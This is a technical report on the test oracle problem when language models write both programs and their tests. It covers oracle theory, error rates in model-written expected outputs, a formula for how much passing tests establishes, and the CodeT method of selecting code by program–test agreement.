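# The test oracle problem when real interpreters run model-written tests

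## Background: tests, expected outputs and the oracle problem

The test oracle problem is the difficulty of knowing the correct output of a program for a given input. Software engineers have studied it since the late 1970s. It has taken a new form now that language models write both programs and their tests, which an interpreter then runs together. ("Interpreter" here means any software that executes a program and reports the result, including compilers and sandboxes.) Whether the run is evidence that the program is correct depends on where the tests' expected outputs came from.

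### The two halves of a test

A unit test runs one small piece of a program, usually a single function, and checks what comes back. Suppose a programmer has to write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. In Python, a test of that function can fit on one line:

```python
assert second_largest([4, 9, 7]) == 7
```

The list `[4, 9, 7]` is the test input, and the 7 on the right is the expected output, which the function should return. The interpreter calls the function on the list and compares the result with 7. If they differ, `assert` stops the program with an error and the test fails.

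This procedure does not depend on what "second-largest" means. If the value on the right were 8, the interpreter would run the line in the same way, and a correct function would fail. A test that a correct program fails is an invalid test.

The 8 would be an obvious slip, but the list `[9, 9, 4]` is more troublesome. Its second-largest number is 9 if you count entries and 4 if you count distinct values. The task's wording fits both readings, though its author probably had one of them in mind. A tester who picks the other has misread the task, even if the choice was reasonable, because a misreading here means any interpretation that differs from what the author intended.

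### Oracles, and programs without one

A test oracle is whatever determines whether a program's output on an input is correct. In a unit test, the oracle is usually the expected output. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to the computer scientist William Howden. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978), Howden described situations in which testing can formally prove a program correct, and collected statistics on how often different testing strategies reveal errors.

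By 1981 Howden had defined the oracle as an "external mechanism" for checking test output, in a passage that the software tester Michael Bolton quotes on his site DevelopSense. Howden's examples are tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal descriptions of the requirements. Because a printed table of values is external to the program, it does not share the program's bugs. Bolton objects that Howden's definition puts too much emphasis on correctness, since oracles can also be wrong. A reference document may be out of date, and a program that checks another program may have bugs of its own.

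Barr and colleagues define an oracle *D* as a function that takes a record *a* of what a tester did to a program and what came back, and returns true or false. The function is partial, meaning that it may give no verdict on some records. The assertion above, for example, gives a verdict on only one list. The ground truth *G* is a hypothetical oracle that always gives the right verdict. An oracle is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)*, meaning that everything it accepts is correct, and complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*, meaning that it accepts everything correct.

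A wrong expected output violates both completeness and soundness. Suppose the task called for distinct values, so the answer for `[9, 9, 4]` is 4, but the tester wrote 9. The test rejects the correct function, violating completeness, and accepts a function that returns 9, violating soundness. Only the rejection produces a failure that someone can investigate. A false agreement occurs when a wrong program passes a wrong test because both encode the same error.

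Howden's tables and hand calculations depend on somebody being able to work out the answer. In the early 1980s Elaine Weyuker studied programs whose correct answers nobody can readily work out, such as long numerical simulations. She called them "non-testable". People write such programs, in a phrase that Barr and colleagues quote, "in order to determine the answer in the first place".

Davis and Weyuker proposed a substitute called the pseudo-oracle. A different team writes another version of the program, perhaps in another programming language, and the tester compares the two outputs. Agreement takes the place of a known answer, and is useful to the extent that the two versions are independent. Weyuker also pointed out that a tester can often recognise a wrong result without knowing the right one. Bolton gives the example of the cosine, which is always between −1 and 1, so an output of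 4.2 is wrong for any input.

### Four kinds of oracle

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the verdict comes from.

A specified oracle comes from a formal statement of what the program should do. One example is a postcondition, which the program checks each time a function returns, such as "the result occurs in the input list". A derived oracle comes from another artefact, such as an earlier version of the program, whose outputs the tester assumes are correct. An implicit oracle needs no knowledge of the task because it detects behaviour that is almost always a fault; the standard example is a crash. When none of these is available, a person acts as the oracle by judging the output.

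Of the publications, 317 cover specified oracles, 245 derived oracles, 76 implicit oracles and 56 ways to cope without an automatic oracle. Although specified oracles are the largest group in the literature, most testers in industry have no formal specification and have to check outputs by hand, according to the survey. Barr and colleagues call this effort the human oracle cost.

Automated test generators have mostly avoided the oracle problem. Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nexus* that these tools focus on finding varied inputs and record whatever the current program outputs as the expected result. Such a test will detect a later change in behaviour, but it cannot show that the original behaviour was correct.

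An expected output that a language model writes from a task description is closest to the derived kind. The survey includes oracles extracted from documentation in this category, and it warns that natural language is ambiguous and that documentation is often imprecise and inconsistent. Researchers at the time either converted the text into a formal specification or restricted the language in which it could be written. A language model will produce an assertion from almost any description without either step, but the description is still ambiguous. The assertion then depends on which interpretation the model used, and the output may not include that information.

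### The code-and-test pipeline

In the arrangement this report examines, a person describes a task in plain language and a model writes one or more candidate programs for it. The same model, or another one, writes tests from the same description. An interpreter runs each program on each test and reports whether it passes. The developer uses the results to select a candidate, send a failing program back to the model for repair, or reward the model during training.

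The pipeline is attractive because nobody has to check an expected output by hand, but one model may act as both developer and tester, working from a single reading of the task. The idea of separating these roles is older than the word "oracle". Barr and colleagues credit Alan Turing with seeing, in 1949, that the tester should be a different person from the developer, with the developer writing assertions and the tester checking them.

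The success of program repair can depend heavily on the tests' expected outputs. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini, a model from OpenAI, faulty programs for HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, along with feedback from a failing test. The share of repaired programs that passed the benchmark's hidden tests was 28% when the model had written the expected outputs directly and 69% when those outputs came from Nexus, an elaborate procedure for debating and correcting them. HumanEval was the most favourable case. On ULT, a benchmark made for test generation, the pass rate rose only from 34% to 39%.

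Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *VIBEPASS* with newer models on hard programming-contest problems, and found that using model-written tests lowered the repair rate on average. Models that knew only that a program had a bug repaired it 47.6% of the time, compared with 41.6% for models that first wrote a test to expose the bug and then worked from that test. The drop disappeared when the model's own test was valid and did expose the bug, which suggests that bad tests caused it.

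"Model-written test" can mean that the model writes both the input and the expected output, or that it writes only the input and the expected output comes from somewhere else. That other source is often a reference solution, a program that people trust to be correct and run to compute or check expected outputs. It can also be a written specification or a general property that every correct output must satisfy. All of these are forms of external grounding, meaning that the check comes from a source other than the model's own reading of the task. A reference solution can still be wrong. Bansal and colleagues call theirs "silver" because each had passed every official test for its problem, but the official tests may be incomplete.

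When a model writes a test's input and expected output in separate steps, the expected output still comes from the model, so the test is not externally grounded. In *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026), models wrote test stubs, which contain an input and a function call but no expected output, and then completed each stub in a separate step. On BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of realistic Python tasks, this raised the share of valid tests written by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini from 61% to 68%. Completing each stub several times and keeping the most common version raised it to 72%. These gains are useful, and voting can remove an arithmetic slip that the model makes one time in five, but if the model misreads the task the same way every time, the most common version will contain that misreading.

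### Why the expected output is the hard half

To write a valid input, a model has to follow a format and some limits, such as a list of integers with at least two entries. To write the expected output, it has to solve the task for that input, usually without running anything. This suggests that most mistakes will be in the expected output. To check, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller relative of GPT-4.1-mini, write complete tests from the task descriptions in seven benchmarks. They then reviewed the incorrect tests by hand and attributed each to either a bad input or a wrong expected output.

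| Benchmark | Bad input (% of incorrect tests) | Wrong expected output (% of incorrect tests) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 11.11 | 88.89 |
| MBPP | 15.38 | 84.62 |
| HumanEval-Pro | 8.57 | 91.43 |
| MBPP-Pro | 17.14 | 82.86 |
| TestEval | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.29 | 79.71 |
| ULT | 9.38 | 90.62 |

Wrong expected outputs account for about 80% or more of the incorrect tests on every benchmark. These percentages are shares of the incorrect tests, so they don't show how common incorrect tests are. They are also reported without counts, and some could come from very small numbers of tests. For example, 8 out of 9 gives the HumanEval figure exactly.

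The table's larger limitation is that it covers GPT-4.1-nano, which was weak at predicting expected outputs even compared with GPT-4.1-mini. When Huang and colleagues fixed the inputs and asked only for expected outputs, GPT-4.1-nano got 72% right on HumanEval and 31% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. GPT-4.1-mini got 80% and 46%. A model that calculates badly will make most of its mistakes in the expected outputs, because they require calculation, so the table is poor evidence about stronger models.

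The newer models that Bansal and colleagues tested show a different pattern. Averaged over twelve of them, 13.6% of tests had a bad input, and a further 8.3% had a good input with the wrong expected output. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the twelve at exposing bugs, still got the output wrong about twice as often as the input (20.2% against 10.4%). Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, had more bad inputs (15.6%) than wrong outputs (4.0%). The task may explain some of this. The models had to expose a subtle bug in a program they could see, which probably pushed them toward inputs at the edge of what the problem allows.

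So we can no longer assume that models get the expected output wrong more often than the input, but the expected output is still harder to check. Bansal and colleagues detected bad inputs with small checking programs that GPT-5-mini wrote from the problem statements. They validated these programs against the official tests, and the method worked for nearly 99% of the problems. To detect wrong outputs, they needed an accepted human solution to each problem, and a developer who already had one would seldom need the pipeline. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, still lists the correctness of oracles as a central challenge because assertions can agree with faulty code.

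The causes of invalid tests matter as well as their number. Taherkhani and colleagues sampled 100 invalid tests, and two graduate students sorted them by cause, agreeing on 79% before a third person settled the rest. Only 7% broke the stated limits on inputs. The largest group, 28%, expected behaviour that the task never requested, such as sorting a list in place when the description only says to return a sorted list. Another 15% misunderstood the logic of the task, 12% misread an edge case, and 12% came from ambiguous or incomplete descriptions. Most of these errors are misreadings of the task, which a model can make as easily in the program as in the test. In *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of models that repair code after a change to the software it relies on, a model that misread a release note tended to write tests that agreed with its misreading.

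## What a passing run establishes and what it leaves open

When a program and its test are based on the same misreading of the task, the interpreter can accurately report a pass, but this only shows what the program did, not whether that behavior was correct.

### What running a program settles

One task from HumanEval makes a useful example because its wording invites a misreading. The function `sort_array` takes a list of non-negative integers and returns a sorted copy, in ascending order if "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd and in descending order if it is even. The intended reading is to add the first entry to the last. *Explain-then-Translate* (2023), a study of translation between programming languages, includes a correct version that needs one line of code:

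```python
def sort_array(array):
    return [] if len(array) == 0 else sorted(array, reverse=(array[0] + array[-1]) % 2 == 0)
```

Running a program like this settles four things, whatever the model that wrote it believes:

- whether it parses, meaning that the text is valid Python
- whether it runs on the given input without an error
- whether it finishes within the time limit
- what value it returns on that input

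A program can parse and still fail when it runs. *Self-Infilling Code Generation* (2023) includes a model's attempt at `sort_array` that contains `sum(array[0], array[-1])`. The line parses, but Python's `sum` needs a list or other collection as its first argument, so it stops with an error when given a number. An empty list, `[]`, doesn't trigger the error because the program handles empty lists earlier and never reaches the faulty line.

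An implicit oracle is enough for the first three items. Fuzzing tools, which run a program on very many inputs, use one to detect crashes and hangs. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) points out that they can miss "silent semantic faults", where the program returns a wrong value with no visible sign of trouble. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) proves a simple version of this limit for statistical programs: a check based only on whether a program runs and its output type must give the same verdict on any two programs that run and return the same type. A version of `sort_array` that returned the list unsorted would pass such a check.

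A crash doesn't always mean the program is wrong either, because the task may rule out the input that caused it. In *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) have models generate inputs and then judge the program's outputs. They discard any input that crashes the program, since it is hard to tell whether the input or the program is at fault, and they accept that this also discards some useful inputs.

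A test also shows whether the returned value equals the expected output. In *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) point out that testers' common claim that a program is at least "correct for the tests we have run" holds only if the oracle is sound. If the expected output is unsound, a pass doesn't show that the program is correct even on the tested input.

### Four combinations of program and test

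The misreading of `sort_array` comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CODET*, where an early OpenAI model wrote programs that add up the whole list instead of its two ends. The researchers blamed the ambiguous wording. (Their selection method, CodeT, ranked these programs first.) In condensed form, the misread program is:

```python
def sort_array(array):
    return sorted(array, reverse=sum(array) % 2 == 0)
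```

Whether a test can separate the two readings depends on its input.

| Input | First plus last | Sum of whole list | Correct order | Order under the misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[2, 4, 3, 0, 1, 5]` | 7 | 15 | ascending | ascending |
| `[2, 4, 3, 0, 1, 5, 6]` | 8 | 21 | descending | ascending |

Both lists are examples in the original task description, which *RFG* (2025) reprints. The other two examples, `[]` and `[5]`, come out the same in either order, so only one of the four rules out the misreading. Chen, Zhang and colleagues had removed all four from their prompts to avoid giving the model real test cases.

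A program and a test can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations.

| Program | Test | What a pass means | What a fail means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Valid | The program is right on this input | Cannot happen |
| Correct | Invalid | Can happen only if the task allows several outputs | The test is wrong, and the program looks wrong |
| Wrong | Valid | The input does not expose the fault | The test has exposed the fault |
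| Wrong | Invalid | False agreement, or two different errors that give the same output | Both are wrong, in different ways |

For the seven-entry list, a valid test expects descending order, so the correct program passes and the program based on the misreading fails. If the test writer also added up the whole list, the test expects ascending order and the results are reversed. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) calls a test "misguided" if it passes on the faulty version of a program and fails on the fixed version, and "effective" if it does the opposite.

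The expected output for the six-entry list is in ascending order under either reading of the task, so the test is valid even if its writer misread the task, and a program based on the misreading also passes. Silva and Perera (2026) call this an accidental pass in *BACE*. It is the ordinary weakness of testing, and an input for which the two readings give different outputs fixes it.

False agreement also occurs outside constructed examples. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes* (2026), a study of models that repair programs, found what it calls overfitting test cases, which the correct program fails and the model's own patch passes.

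A wrong program can also pass an invalid test without sharing its error. *RFG* prints an answer from the language model LLaDA that adds the correct two entries but swaps the directions, sorting in descending order when the sum is odd. On the seven-entry list this program returns ascending order, as the misread test expects, so it passes. Two different mistakes can easily produce the same output here because only two outputs are plausible. A second test, on the six-entry list, exposes the swapped program, but the misread program will agree with the misread tests on every list. Silva and Perera call any pass by a wrong program on a broken test "coincidental", which describes the swapped program's pass better than the misread program's.

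### What a failure shows

When a program fails a test, at least one of the two is wrong, but the run doesn't show which. If a model assumes that the test is right, it may change the correct `sort_array` by replacing `array[0] + array[-1]` with `sum(array)`. The test then passes even though both it and the program are now wrong, and there is no longer a failure to investigate.

When a program fails a model-written test, the test itself may be wrong. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had four models write a program and ten tests for each task, and checked the tests against the benchmarks' own solutions. On HumanEval, a set of basic Python tasks, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got about 90% of the expected outputs right, but only 59% of its test suites had every expected output right. A correct program will fail any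 suite that contains a wrong expected output. On HumanEval and MBPP, another set of basic Python tasks, programs that failed their tests were more often correct than wrong.

For GPT-4o on HumanEval, the published rates imply that at least 70% of failures were the test's fault. About 41% of the test suites contained a wrong expected output, while only about 12% of the programs were wrong, even by the stricter version of the benchmark. Even if every wrong program had fallen on a task with a bad suite, correct programs would still have failed on about 29% of tasks. On LiveCodeBench, where the models' programs were wrong much more often, a failure was more likely to mean that the program was wrong. A failure is therefore weaker evidence against a program when the model is good at the task, unless its tests have improved as much as its programs.

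Silva and Perera tested AgentCoder, a system that repairs programs until they pass generated tests, on 80 recent LiveCodeBench problems. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b solved 57.5% when it answered directly and 52.1% inside AgentCoder. Its score fell from 96% to 80% on the easy problems and barely changed on the hard ones. Silva and Perera attribute the drop to faulty tests that spoil correct programs, which fits the larger loss on easy problems, where most programs were already correct. However, the scores varied a lot between the three runs. AgentCoder also raised GPT-5-Mini's score from 45.0% to 57.5%, so generated tests can be useful even when some of them reject correct programs.

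Papers use the standard labels for these errors in different ways. In *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), a false positive is a test that fails when it should pass. Chen, Tao and colleagues use the same term for a wrong program that passes. *Harden and Catch* also notes that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's. If whoever wrote `sort_array` had wanted the sum of the whole list, every "right" and "wrong" in the example would be swapped, but the interpreter's output would be the same.

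### How much a run of passes is worth

Suppose a model writes a program and *n* tests for each of 1,000 tasks, and we keep the programs that pass all their tests. How many of the kept programs are correct?

Suppose a model writes a program and tests for each of 1,000 tasks, and on 5% of the tasks the program and its tests share a misreading. Those 50 wrong programs pass however many tests there are. On the other 950 tasks, assume that the tests are valid and that 70% of the programs are correct. The 665 correct programs all pass. If each of the 285 wrong programs has a 50% chance of passing any one test, about 143 pass a single test, and fewer than one is expected to pass ten tests.

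The share of surviving programs that are correct is therefore 665 out of about 858 after one test, or 78%, and 665 out of about 715 after ten, or 93%. In general:

P(correct | *n* passes) = (1 − *m*)*c* / [(1 − *m*)(*c* + (1 − *c*)*b*ⁿ) + *m*]

| Tests passed | *m* = 0.05 | *m* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 77.6% | 82.4% |
| 3 | 88.6% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 91.9% | 98.7% |
| 10 | 93.0% | 99.96% |
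| Limit | 93.0% | 100% |

As *n* grows, *b*ⁿ approaches zero and the formula approaches (1 − *m*)*c* / [(1 − *m*)*c* + *m*], which is 665/715 here, or about 93.0%. More tests remove programs that passed by chance, but none that passed because of a shared misreading. Tests that are better at exposing faults only reach the same limit with fewer passes. With *b* = 0.2, the value Silva and Perera use for their generated tests, three passes already give 92.7%.

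Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2026), in *Skeleton Coding*, prove a similar result for programs that return identical outputs but differ in some other way the user cares about, such as how easy they are to maintain. Tests of the output can't change the odds between such programs, so if a user wants more confidence than those odds allow, no finite set of tests will provide it. In the example above, the odds between a correct program and one that shares a misreading with its tests stay at 665 to 50 throughout testing.

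### What the formula leaves out

The formula simplifies a lot, and some of the simplifications matter more than others.

It treats *c* as one number, but *c* varies with both the model and the task. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method for simulating physical structures. Claude Fable 5.1 got 87.1% of its programs right at the first attempt, and DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 got 32.9%. If 5% of programs shared a misreading with their tests in both cases, at most about 95% and 87% of the programs that passed every test would be correct. Results varied even more by task. On the hardest one, the models together succeeded in 4 of 75 attempts, and with the same 5%, only about half of the programs that passed every test would be correct.

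The value of *b* also varies, because some faults are much easier to expose than others. The misread `sort_array` gives the wrong order whenever the entries between the first and the last add up to an odd number. This happens for about half of random lists with three or more entries, so *b* is close to 0.5. It never happens for lists of one or two entries, so even a thousand such tests would miss the fault. Golatkar and colleagues give an extreme example, with two designs for the same program that each allow 1,024 possible behaviours. Under one design, ten tests are enough to identify the right behaviour, because each rules out half of the wrong programs. Under the other, each test rules out at most one wrong program, so 1,023 tests are needed.

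Averaging over easy and hard faults makes the formula too optimistic. Suppose half of the wrong programs fail every test and the other half pass every test. The average *b* is 0.5, but half of the wrong programs still pass however many tests are run, and even with *m* = 0 the share of correct programs rises no higher than 82%. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes a fault planted in an air traffic simulator that made an aircraft's holding pattern 24% too narrow. The error was well outside the test's 6% tolerance, but the test passed because it computed the expected width with the same code at the same wrong speed, which made the expected width too narrow as well. When Canedo took the expected width from published flight procedures instead, the tests caught 8 more of 46 planted faults.

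The figures from Chen, Tao and colleagues show that the assumption that tests are valid unless there is a shared misreading is false. The assumption also means that the formula can't be used to interpret failures, since every failure in it is the program's fault. *CVeDRL* (2026), which trains a small model to write tests, instead gives each test a probability *p* of being valid. Under its derivation, a pass is evidence of correctness if *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the probability that the test reaches a fault. If tests always reach the fault, they only need to be valid more than half the time. But the derivation treats the tests as independent and has no term for a shared misreading, so the risk of choosing a wrong program falls towards zero as the number of tests grows.

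GPT-4o's errors in expected outputs on HumanEval do not appear to be independent. If each of a suite's ten expected outputs had a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others, about 34% of suites would be entirely correct. The actual figure was 59%, so the wrong outputs must have been concentrated in particular tasks. They could cluster because the model misread those tasks or because the calculations were hard. In either case, ten tests of one task carry less information than ten independent tests.

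The formula slightly underestimates the limit because it assumes that a program with a shared misreading always passes, when such a program could also fail because of ordinary bugs. If those bugs are as common as in other programs and the tests catch them equally well, the limit no longer depends on *c* and becomes 1 − *m*, or 95% instead of 93%. Raising it further requires lowering *m*, which depends on how often the writer of the tests makes the same mistake as the writer of the program.

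## Selecting code by agreement with generated tests

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can write a different program each time it gets the same task. In 2022 code-davinci-002, a model from OpenAI's Codex series, solved 47.0% of HumanEval tasks with a single program. When it wrote 100 programs per task, it produced at least one correct program for 92.1% of the tasks. Someone still had to pick out a correct program without knowing the right answers.

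CodeT, a method by Chen, Zhang and colleagues for selecting code, uses the same model to write both programs and tests, then looks for programs and tests that agree with each other.

### How CodeT picks a program

CodeT has five steps:

1. The model writes 100 programs from the task description.
2. The same model writes the tests. Its prompt contains the description, an empty function body, a comment about checking the function's correctness, and the word `assert`, which the model continues. CodeT keeps up to five well-formed assertions from each of 100 samples, so a task can have as many as 500 tests.
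3. An interpreter runs every program on every test. The results form a pass matrix, with one row per program and one column per test.
4. CodeT groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group, together with the tests it passes, is a consensus set.
5. CodeT multiplies the number of programs in each set by the number of tests, and returns any program from the set with the highest score.

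The idea comes from RANSAC, a 1981 procedure for fitting a model to data that contains many bad points. RANSAC repeatedly guesses a model from a few points, counts how many other points agree with it, and keeps the model with the most agreement.

*B⁴* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example that shows how the scoring works. The task is to return the sum of two numbers. Programs 1 and 2 are correct, and tests 4 and 5 have wrong expected outputs, but a selection method can use only the passes and failures.

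| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 |
| 2 (correct) | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 |
| 3 (wrong) | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 |
| 4 (wrong) | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail | 2 |

The simplest method is to count passes, which selects program 3 because it passes both invalid tests, even though it fails a valid one. CodeT finds three consensus sets. Programs 1 and 2 pass the same three tests and score 2 × 3 = 6, program 3 scores 1 × 4 = 4, and program 4 scores 1 × 2 = 2. CodeT therefore returns one of the correct programs.

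If the model had written program 3 twice, both copies would pass the same four tests, so their set would score 2 × 4 = 8 and beat the correct pair's 6. CodeT would switch to program 3 only because the model repeated a mistake.

### Counting tests and counting programs

A third approach runs all the programs on the same inputs, groups those that return the same outputs, and picks the largest group. It does not use the tests' expected outputs. AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, and MBR-exec, a method that Freda Shi and colleagues published the same year, both work this way. In the example above, this approach would pick programs 1 and 2, and adding a second copy of program 3 would produce a tie.

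Output clustering ignores expected outputs, so invalid ones can't mislead it, but it can go wrong on hard tasks, where a model may write many programs that return `None`, zero or an empty string whatever the input. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that these trivial programs can form a large group. CodeT gives them a low score because they pass few tests.

The table compares the methods on HumanEval with three Codex models. Each figure is the pass@1 rate, the percentage of tasks for which the single chosen program passes the benchmark's hidden tests. The researchers built their own version of AlphaCode's clustering because the model that generated AlphaCode's inputs was not available.

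| Method | code-cushman-001 | code-davinci-001 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program, no selection | 33.5 | 39.0 | 47.0 |
| Most tests passed | 29.9 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| Largest group by outputs | 39.6 | 41.6 | 55.1 |
| Largest group by tests passed | 41.2 | 44.4 | 55.9 |
| CodeT | 44.5 | 50.2 | 65.8 |

For the two weaker models, selecting programs by the number of tests they passed gave worse results than writing a single program and running no tests. An odd program can win such a count by passing many invalid tests, as program 3 did. Pass counting helped code-davinci-002, however, which wrote better tests. CodeT gave the best result for all three models, so the two counts it combines seem to contain different information.

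The version of CodeT behind these results takes the square root of the number of programs before multiplying it by the number of tests passed, because the researchers thought that passing more tests was stronger evidence than having more copies. Under the plain product, one program that passes five tests ties with five programs that pass one test each. With the square root, the single program scores 5 and the group of five scores about 2.2. In the example with two copies of program 3, the wrong set still scores higher, by 5.7 to 4.2.

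### The two assumptions

CodeT assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently and at random, and that wrong programs are diverse, so two of them rarely pass the same tests by chance. *UCoder* (2025), which uses a similar grouping to train a model without human-written answers, states the second assumption as "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse".

Sampling programs and tests independently provides limited reassurance. Suppose a model independently writes 100 programs and 100 tests, and misreads the task in 40% of each. For simplicity, suppose also that it makes no other mistakes and that every test can tell the two readings apart. The correct set then scores 60 × 60 = 3,600, while the misread set scores 40 × 40 = 1,600. CodeT therefore returns a correct program, whereas a program picked at random would be correct 60% of the time.

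If the model instead misreads the task in 60% of the draws, the scores swap. CodeT will then return a misread program, while a random pick would still be correct 40% of the time. The draws are independent in both cases. CodeT selects whichever reading is more common in the draws, so it improves the average score only if the right reading is the more common one on most of the tasks where the draws are split.

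The second assumption is therefore the one that matters, and it is often a good approximation. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested it with four models on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more hidden tests. Each model wrote a program for each of the 164 tasks, and the researchers compared the programs' outputs on about 25 benchmark inputs per task. All four programs agreed on 147 tasks, and 95.2% of those shared answers were correct. On the other 17 tasks, the most common behaviour was correct only 52.9% of the time.

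Agreement was clearly informative. But these percentages imply that all four models agreed on a wrong program for seven tasks, nearly half of the 15 that the vote got wrong. Overall, the vote got 90.9% of tasks right, slightly less than the best of the four models alone (93.3%).

### Where CodeT's gains came from

CodeT raised code-davinci-002's score from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval and from 58.1% to 67.7% on MBPP. The previous best published result on HumanEval was 42.7%. These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, since small open models often solve more than 80% of HumanEval+ with one program per problem.

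The gains were much smaller in absolute terms on harder problems. On APPS, a collection of problems from coding websites, CodeT raised the score from 27.2% to 34.6% at the introductory level but only from 1.8% to 2.2% at the competition level. On CodeContests, the score rose from 0.7% to 2.1%. The model wrote 1,000 programs for each CodeContests problem, and at least one was correct on 13.9% of the problems, so CodeT usually failed to select a correct program when there was one.

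The quality of the tests made a large difference. When code-davinci-002 wrote the tests for weaker models' programs, all the scores went up:

| Model that wrote the programs | HumanEval, own tests | HumanEval, stronger model's tests | MBPP, own tests | MBPP, stronger model's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | 44.5 | 47.1 | 55.4 | 59.7 |
| code-davinci-001 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 61.9 | 64.3 |
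| InCoder-6B | 20.6 | 26.8 | 34.4 | 50.3 |
| CodeGen-Mono-16B | 36.7 | 47.7 | 49.5 | 60.0 |

InCoder and CodeGen, the two models from outside OpenAI, had written the least accurate tests of their own, and they gained the most. A stronger model makes fewer errors, and a different model may also make different errors, which would keep some wrong code from agreeing with wrong tests. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

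The number of tests mattered less. With only ten test samples per task and one test taken from each, code-davinci-002 still got about half of the full gain on HumanEval, reaching 56.5%.

Real examples of correct behaviour helped more than any of this. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues put the worked examples back into HumanEval's task descriptions, code-cushman-001's score with CodeT rose from 44.5% to 58.6%, although its score without CodeT fell from 33.5% to 31.7%. They attribute the gain to the model copying the examples into its tests. If so, part of the improvement came from expected outputs that a person had written.

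In another experiment, the researchers added one real example to each CodeContests description and discarded every program that failed it. A random pick from the remaining programs was correct 9.9% of the time, compared with 3.2% for CodeT without the filter. Using CodeT after the filter gave 9.6%, so the generated tests brought no further improvement. They were more useful on the introductory APPS problems, where the filter alone reached 43.6%, CodeT alone 47.3%, and the two together 49.6%.

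### When the wrong set wins

The model code-cushman-001 wrote at least one correct program for about 127 of HumanEval's 164 tasks. CodeT ranked a wrong set first on 53 of those, so it failed on roughly four in ten of the tasks where it could have succeeded.

The researchers went through the 53 tasks by hand and attributed 20% of them to problems such as ambiguous descriptions, corner cases that no test covered, and missing import statements. They attributed the rest to the model's failure to understand the description. Poor coverage doesn't look like the main problem, since code-cushman-001's tests executed an average of 95% of the statements in the reference solutions.

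They also called a test "toxic" if the reference solution fails it but at least one of the generated programs passes it. In the addition example, tests 4 and 5 are toxic. A toxic test adds to the score of a wrong set, whereas an invalid test that every program fails is harmless to CodeT because it adds nothing to any set's score. Toxic tests include every false agreement, along with cases where a program and a test make different mistakes that happen to give the same output.

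The CodeT paper shows the two competing sets for six HumanEval tasks. The scores below are calculated from its counts, using the square root of the number of programs.

| Task | Correct set (programs, tests) | Wrong set (programs, tests) | Score of correct set | Score of wrong set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `below_threshold` | 61, 218 | 30, 226 | 1,703 | 1,238 |
| `below_zero` | 79, 248 | 6, 255 | 2,204 | 625 |
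| `remove_vowels` | 31, 170 | 41, 147 | 947 | 941 |
| `sort_array` | 3, 158 | 4, 138 | 274 | 276 |
| `prime_length` | 9, 222 | 20, 205 | 666 | 917 |
| `minSubArraySum` | 7, 96 | 16, 102 | 254 | 408 |

The first two rows show why CodeT counts programs. The `below_threshold` task is to check whether every number in a list is below a limit, and the wrong programs also accept a number equal to the limit. They pass eight more tests than the correct programs, so pass counting would choose them. CodeT chooses correctly because there are twice as many correct programs as wrong ones.

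In `remove_vowels`, the wrong programs don't handle capital letters. They outnumber the correct ones, and the plain product would rank them first by 6,027 to 5,270. With the square root, the correct set leads by less than 1%.

The misreading of `sort_array` from the previous section outscores the correct reading by a similarly small margin. Four programs with the misreading pass 138 tests, and three correct ones pass 158. Pass counting would rank the correct set higher, and so would using a cube root instead of the square root, which suggests that some of these failures come from how the score is tuned.

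This sort of tuning cannot help with `minSubArraySum`, which asks for the smallest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. The wrong programs restart their running total whenever it drops below zero, which is the standard trick for finding the *largest* sum. Their set has more programs and more tests than the correct set, so any score that rises with both counts will rank it higher. Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe this as the most common way for CodeT to fail. The model misunderstands the problem, then writes both programs and tests that match its misunderstanding.

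The researchers chose these six tasks as illustrations, so the table doesn't show how often each pattern occurs.

### Using the chosen program to filter the tests

Researchers were still using both scoring rules in 2026. *SPARK* (2026) ranks programs by CodeT's agreement score and breaks ties with measures of code quality. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) returns to counting passes, but with a model trained to write better tests. The method generates tests aimed at each candidate program and runs every candidate on all of them.

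ConVerTest, the test-writing method from Taherkhani and colleagues, also uses agreement, but to decide which tests to keep. After completing each test by majority vote, the model writes several programs. It checks each program by asking itself questions about the draft, answering them and revising the code. ConVerTest then uses CodeT's score with the square root to select the best program, and discards every test that this program fails.

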